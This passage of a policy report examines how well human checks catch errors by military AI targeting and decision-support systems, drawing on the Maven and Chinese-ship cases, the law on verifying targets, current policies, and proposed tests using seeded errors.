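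Maven still cannot correct the official databases. If an analyst removes a site from one day's list but nobody corrects the database entry, the site can reappear on a later list or reach a unit that uses different software. The analyst's 2019 note was lost in much the same way, because it was kept separately from the official record.

Nobody has published how many errors the new checks find or how many correct targets they flag. If they flag 300 of every 1,000 targets and only three of those 300 are wrong, reviewers will find 99 false alarms for every error and may soon stop looking closely. According to CNN, the earlier warnings failed because commanders bypassed them, which gives some reason for concern. Some defence officials and outside experts told Bloomberg that outdated intelligence could still cause deadly mistakes.

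### The Chinese ship, 2026

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces made plans to intercept it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

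Officials determined that the report was wrong because a chatbot used by an analyst had misidentified the cargo, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which relays CNN's account. Mehta notes in *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* that they found the mistake shortly before the planned operation and called it off. One source said the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war". CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and Central Command did not immediately comment.

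How the analyst used the chatbot is unknown. The chatbot may have translated a cargo list, summarised other reports or guessed what a piece of equipment was for from its description. Errors in each task would need a different remedy. A link to the original cargo list would help a reader spot a bad translation, but it would take an engineer to spot a mistaken belief about what a valve is for. It is also unknown whether the report's readers were told that AI had contributed to it.

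The officers who received the report may have seen only a finished document with an analyst's authority behind it. If so, they were in the same position as the commander in the depot example. They seem to have had more time than an air defence crew, because a ship takes hours or days to reach port and preparing to board it also takes time. Somebody used that time to find the error, but CNN did not report who it was or what made them look.

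### Early Maven strikes in Syria and Somalia

In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for Airwars published on 18 November, Shabibi (2026) examines some of the first places where American forces used Maven. Relying on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, Shabibi writes that the software reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017.

A correct detection can still lead to a disputed strike, as happened in Syria. During the 2019 raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, most American surveillance was focused on his compound. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike. The strike killed two men and severely injured a third, Barakat, who told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

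Maven correctly recognised a vehicle. If Barakat's account is right, the mistake was to infer that the people in it were a threat because it was near a raid. An explanation of why the software recognised a vehicle could not have shown who they were. The software still affected the outcome, because without the alert the commander might never have noticed them.

Shabibi compares civilian harm in Somalia before and after Maven's arrival, and finds that it increased, with no indication that the software reduced it. A partner version in The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, presents this as an answer to advocates who claim that Maven made targeting more accurate. This answer is fair in that advocates should provide evidence for their claim.

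The comparison cannot show that Maven caused the additional harm. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, and American forces then struck more often. If, to use invented figures, strikes had risen from 20 to 60 a year and civilian deaths from 10 to 30, deaths would have tripled while deaths per strike stayed the same. Maven might still be partly responsible if it had helped forces find enough targets for the extra strikes. It might also have prevented some deaths that the looser rules would have caused.

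To separate these effects, a researcher would need to know which strikes used Maven, and that information remains classified. With it, the researcher could compare strikes with and without the software in the same months and under the same rules, and count civilian deaths per strike as well as in total. Even that comparison could make Maven look more harmful than it was, because commanders may have used it mainly for the most difficult targets.

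### What the cases share and where they differ

The table leaves out Somalia, because Shabibi's analysis there covers a whole campaign and not one decision.

| Case | What the operators saw | Time available | Evidence of error | Could a better explanation have revealed it? | Basis of the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Correct altitude on a small screen, and false reports from colleagues | 3 minutes 40 seconds | Climbing flight, civilian code, timetable | Partly, by showing "ascending" | Official inquiry with recordings |
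| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | "Anti-radiation missile" and no valid identification signal | About 1 minute | Other units' view of air traffic; the flight path a little later | Only if testers had already found the weakness | Official inquiry |
| Lavender, from 2023 | A name the system had marked | About 20 seconds, by one officer's account | Unknown for individual cases | Perhaps, with time to follow it up | Anonymous officers; the Israeli military disputes it |
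| Barisha, Syria, 2019 | A vehicle near a raid | Unknown | The survivor's account, available only afterwards | No | A survivor and a journalist's book; the US military rejected the claim |
| Minab, 2026 | A building coded as military, and reportedly alerts about old data | Days or longer | New images, a website, the 2019 note | Yes for reviewers; doubtful for commanders who bypassed alerts | Images and public records; anonymous officials on the cause |
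| Chinese ship, 2026 | An intelligence report based partly on a chatbot's mistake | Probably hours or days | Unknown, but officials found it in time | Unknown | Four anonymous sources |

In the Vincennes, Tornado and Minab cases, evidence of the error existed before anyone fired. On the Vincennes, it was on a smaller screen a few steps from the captain. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked the communications equipment to see what other units saw. At Minab, the evidence was spread across an unconnected intelligence tool, newer images and the public internet. An explanation of how the software reached its output would not have helped much in any of these cases.

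The cases differ most in when a check could have succeeded. The Patriot crew had a minute, in which they could do little that their training and the software's designers had not prepared them to do. Someone could have found the error at Minab at any time in the years before the war, but an extra minute at final approval would probably not have helped without a newer image. The Vincennes crew would have done better to believe their system, so overruling systems more often is not always better.

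These failures became public because people died or war nearly broke out, so they cannot show how often human checks succeed. When an analyst removes a school from a target list, the public does not hear about it. Hindsight also makes the evidence look more obvious than it was. The 2019 note stands out now that the outcome is known, but it was one entry among many in a tool that the people building the target list did not use.

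Near misses would help correct both problems, if armed forces recorded and studied them. The Chinese ship may be the most useful case to investigate, because someone found the error in time and other headquarters could copy what that person did.

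## What do law and policy require of the check, and how could it be tested?

The law requires armed forces to check what they attack, but it does not specify how long a check must take or how many errors it must catch. Some policies on military AI call for training or outputs that operators can understand, but none of those described here sets a minimum time for review. A force that wants to know whether its operators catch wrong recommendations has to test the operators.

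### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one. More than 170 states have joined the treaty. The United States, Israel and Iran have not, but the ICRC regards the duty to take all feasible precautions as customary law, which also binds states that have not joined.

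States generally take "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances at the time, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. If the depot is not an urgent target and a drone can reach it in 15 minutes, sending the drone is feasible. Much less is feasible for a ship's crew with 60 seconds to stop a missile.

The meaning is less clear when software sets the pace. Suppose a headquarters sends a commander a new recommendation every 20 seconds. The commander cannot wait for a drone, but the headquarters chose that rate, and its staff also plan and decide upon attacks. It is hard to see why a shortage of time they created should excuse them. They could reply that surprise required hundreds of simultaneous strikes. Military considerations do count, but that reply is weak for fixed sites. At the 2023 REAIM panel that Woodcock recorded, Davison asked whether humanitarian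 law sets a speed limit, and left the question open.

Davison also warned against treating a system's output as a legal judgement. Software may detect the shape of a tank, but whether attacking it is lawful depends on what is happening around it. The ICRC considers that a commander who relies on a single output to decide whether something is a military objective is unlikely to meet the legal duty. Its recommendations match the conditions Davison gave the panel for a meaningful check. The ICRC also notes that slowing down, or "tactical patience", is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties.

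Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo's *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025) examines the legal risks of such systems in the targeting cycle, the steps from setting objectives to assessing a strike. Kahn and colleagues cite Dorsey and Bo among scholars who warn that badly integrated systems can turn active decision-makers into passive recipients of output. Kahn and colleagues also cite the pair for the point that the fault usually lies in human error rather than the software, unless procedures tell operators to follow recommendations uncritically. In that case, whoever wrote the procedures may be more responsible than the operator.

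Others argue that decision support helps armed forces obey the law. Commanders must assess information from all available sources, and software can search far more of it than staff can in the same time. Staff may be unable to look through patrol reports by hand for each of 1,000 sites, but a program could do so in minutes. This is a good argument for using software to search and compare records. Such software also raises the legal standard, because a force that can use it to flag an old image in a second can hardly claim that checking the date was not feasible.

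Whether civilians benefit depends on whether the force uses the time it saves to examine each target more carefully or to strike more targets. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* describes a gap between claims that these systems increase precision and compliance and what happens in practice. It proposes building accountability into design, targeting procedures and legal reviews. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be lawful, but lawyers disagree about whether software that only advises is any of these.

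### What current policies ask for

The main American policy, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, as well as training and an interface that trained operators can readily understand. But it was written for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, a House committee wants to extend it to AI that supports or recommends decisions about force, including target development and planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change", suggesting that the directive does not cover most decision support now.

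The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 covers decision support but focuses mainly on speed. It calls for the department to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. That leaves little time to find out how a new model changes the mistakes operators make.

International texts address automation bias more directly but are not binding. The 2023 Political Declaration on military AI, endorsed by nearly 60 countries as of October 2024, says states should train personnel to understand a system's limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". A provisional May 2025 text from the UN expert group on autonomous weapons calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" that bias. Kahn and colleagues quote both texts, neither of which explains how a state would show that its measures had worked.

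The REAIM summits have also produced voluntary commitments. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, about 60 countries supported a "Blueprint for Action". One of its aims is that personnel should be able to understand and explain AI outputs. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the closing declaration, and the United States and China were among those that did not.

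The most recent and vaguest international step is a reported agreement between Presidents Trump and Xi that humans should be involved in military AI decisions. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it in November (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*), but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained it. Even if both governments honoured the agreement, the commander who approved the grain store strike in four seconds would comply with it, because a human was involved.

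That weakness came up at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission in Washington on 16 September. The commission, a group of House members, cannot itself pass laws. Its notice for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), mentioned decision support and the erosion of meaningful human control. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

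### What Congress may add

Congress could turn some of these aims into law through the annual defence bill. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a committee draft from June that would require systems to record the data and logic used to select targets. The draft would also create a repository for failures and near misses, where a case like the Chinese ship would belong. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

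Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) explains that the Senate rules would cover AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons. Commanders and operators would have to be able to understand the context, supervise the use of force, and intervene in it or end it. They would be trained to question and override AI outputs. The Pentagon would sort systems into two risk tiers, with a level of human judgement for each. The House version would have the Pentagon write its own rules on training, testing, human intervention and record-keeping.

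Just Security points out that the proposals leave open how much time, information and independence an operator needs. They also contain little about how training should deal with over-reliance. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, proposes a legal minimum decision time, but for autonomous lethal weapons. A single minimum would work badly for decision support. An operator responding to a missile can't wait ten minutes, and the same ten minutes wouldn't help an operator check a depot if no new image is available.

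| Text | Does it bind? | Does it cover decision support? | What it asks for on explanations, review time or training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 57 | Yes, for states that have joined; similar customary duties bind others | Yes, whenever people use it to plan or decide an attack | None by name; everything feasible to verify the target |
| ICRC recommendations | No | Yes | Outputs users can understand and challenge, time to deliberate, suitable training |
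| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, within the Pentagon | Mostly not | An understandable interface and training |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | No | Yes | Training, including on automation bias |
| UN expert group's text, May 2025 | No, provisional | No, autonomous weapons only | Measures against automation bias |
| REAIM blueprint, 2024 | No | Yes | Personnel able to understand and explain outputs |
| US AI strategy, January 2026 | Yes, within the Pentagon | Yes | No minimum review time; fast adoption of new models |
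| Senate and House drafts, 2026 | Only if enacted | Yes | Training; review time left undefined |
| Lantos Commission hearing, September 2026 | No | Yes | Nothing required; witnesses doubted that approval is enough |
| US–China understanding, November 2026 | No written text | Unclear | Human involvement, with no published details |

### A test before the system enters service

Many of the proposed tests would measure how well the software performs, but not whether people catch its mistakes. A bill from Senator Elissa Slotkin, for example, would allow certain autonomous weapons only if their error rate was no higher than that of trained operators. A decision support system could meet that standard even if its operators approved every error it made. Senator Adam Schiff's bill comes closer to testing the human check, because it would require testers to assess how people and machines work together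 in settings with a realistic civilian presence.

*AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) recommends that operators involved in lethal operations pass an examination and that units using decision support regularly renew a certificate. A force could base both on a test in which it mixes wrong recommendations with right ones and counts how many of the wrong ones operators reject.

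The test workload has to resemble the real one. In a court filing quoted by Just Security, the Pentagon's AI chief declared that a version of Grok had contributed to work in Maven that supported strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours. That is about one target every three minutes across the whole operation. Testers would need to find out how often a recommendation reaches each operator, on busy days as well as average ones. They should also include radio calls and log entries, and run some sessions at the end of a long shift.

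Seeded errors should cover the different ways recommendations go wrong, including outdated images, misread images and mistranslated words in reports. For most errors, the operator should be able to find evidence that exposes the mistake, such as a patrol report or a new drone image. Otherwise, a missed error shows only that the operator had nothing to check. A few cases should have no such evidence, to test whether operators postpone the decision when they cannot verify the target.

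Errors should also be rarer in the test than in most of the laboratory experiments. If a system is wrong 2 percent of the time in service, a test with the same error rate will give a better idea of how closely operators check it, though it will take longer.

To find out whether explanations help, testers can randomly assign operators to three groups. The first sees only the recommendations, the second also sees the explanations, and the third works from the same evidence without the system. If the second group rejects more wrong recommendations than the first without rejecting many more right ones, the explanations are worth keeping. Comparing the first two groups with the third shows whether the system improves decisions. Testers should give all three groups the same amount of time, because an explanation may help only if operators have enough time left to act on it after reading it.

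The force should set its pass marks before anyone sees the results. It might require operators to catch at least 80 percent of the seeded errors and reject no more than 5 percent of the correct recommendations. With 20 errors in 1,000 recommendations, operators who exactly met both marks would prevent 16 wrong approvals but make 49 wrong rejections. Compared with approving everything, the check is worthwhile if a wrong approval does more than about three times as much harm as a wrong rejection. For missile defence, the force might set a much lower limit on wrong rejections.

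### How many seeded errors are enough?

Suppose the force wants operators who catch only 80 percent of errors to have less than a 5 percent chance of passing. Under the strictest rule, which allows no misses, 14 seeded errors would be enough, because these operators would catch all 14 only 4.4 percent of the time (0.8^14). But operators who catch 90 percent of errors would pass only 23 percent of the time. A useful test also has to let good operators pass, which requires more seeded errors and some allowance for misses.

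| Seeded errors | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if operators catch 80% | Chance of passing if operators catch 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 4.4% | 23% |
| 50 | 5 | 4.8% | 62% |
| 100 | 13 | 4.7% | 88% |

A test with 100 seeded errors at a rate of 2 percent needs 5,000 recommendations. Twenty operators could each review 250, including five seeded errors. At three minutes per recommendation, each operator would need 12.5 hours, or about two shifts.

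These figures assume that misses are independent. In practice, some operators will catch nearly everything and others very little, so five results from one person provide less information than one result from each of five people. If the correlation between one operator's results is 0.2, the number of seeded errors must be multiplied by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2, or 1.8. The force then needs 180 errors and 36 operators.

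Testing whether explanations help takes even more seeded errors. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 70 to 85 percent, testers need about 120 for each version of the screen, or about 216 after the same adjustment. It is much easier to measure how often users reject good advice, because nearly all the recommendations in the test are right.

A good overall score can also hide a dangerous weakness. If ten of the 100 errors involve outdated records, operators could miss all ten, catch the other 90 and still pass. The force therefore needs a separate score for each serious kind of error. Even if operators caught all 20 test errors of one kind, the force could be 95 percent confident only that they catch at least 86 percent of such errors.

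### Logs and checks in service

Operators may check less closely after months of correct recommendations, so a force also needs to monitor them in service. A log can record how long each recommendation was on the screen, whether the operator opened the sources and whether they approved it. The log should also record the model version, the reason for any rejection and what later happened to the rejected target.

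A short review time can prove that an operator did not check a recommendation. If opening and reading a source takes at least eight seconds, an operator who approves after four seconds has not read it. A long review time doesn't prove that a check took place, because an operator who approves after three minutes may have been working carefully or talking on the radio. Similarly, if operators override the system less often, the system may have improved or they may have stopped checking its recommendations.

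To tell these apart, a separate team could thoroughly re-examine a random sample of approvals, if possible before the strikes. If the team found no errors in 300 approvals, the share of wrong approvals would probably be below 1 percent. Across the 13,000 targets that American forces struck in Iran, that could still mean up to 130 wrong strikes, so a force may want a larger sample.

Probasco and colleagues also recommend that each unit appoint an officer to record system flaws and users' mistakes, much as units already report accidents. According to Just Security, few of the bills in Congress would require anyone to report failures caused by over-reliance. An incident repository limited to software faults would omit a case in which the software flagged the data as old and a commander approved the strike anyway.

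### Cost, secrecy and recognisable tests

The test with 36 operators would take 450 hours of their time. If preparing each of the 180 errors took four hours, the total would be 1,170 hours, or about seven months of work for one person. That is little work for a system with 100,000 users, but a force would have to repeat at least part of the test for different tasks and whenever the model or screen changed substantially. Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for its operational test office by two-thirds, while the Senate draft would give that office more to do.

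Armed forces have good reason to keep some results secret. If operators failed to spot nine in ten inflatable decoys, for example, an enemy who learned this would use more of them. But a force can publish its method, its pass marks and whether a system passed, and show the details to legislators and inspectors with security clearance. It should also hide the seeded errors from the supplier, who might otherwise design the screen to expose those errors.

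Operators may learn to recognise the tests instead of the errors. If every planted image is exactly three years old, or the altered records have an unusual format, a high score is weak evidence that operators can catch real errors. Testers can check for this by altering some correct recommendations in the same way. If operators reject these more often than other correct recommendations, they are probably reacting to the alterations. Basing new tests on real errors and near misses would make them harder to recognise.

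Operators who know they are being tested will probably check more carefully than usual, so the test is likely to overstate how well they catch errors. Inserting errors unannounced during normal work would measure this more accurately. Airport security services already insert images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags. Many commanders would reasonably refuse to allow planted targets in a live targeting system during combat, even with a safeguard to stop those targets from being passed to weapons. They could use a separate copy of the system during exercises instead.

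Operators who expect planted errors may check real recommendations more closely. But an officer who notices a school on the target list might assume it is a test, reject it and tell nobody. If the error was real, the database entry would stay wrong. Every rejection should lead to the same report and follow-up, and operators should not learn whether an error was planted until they have sent the report.
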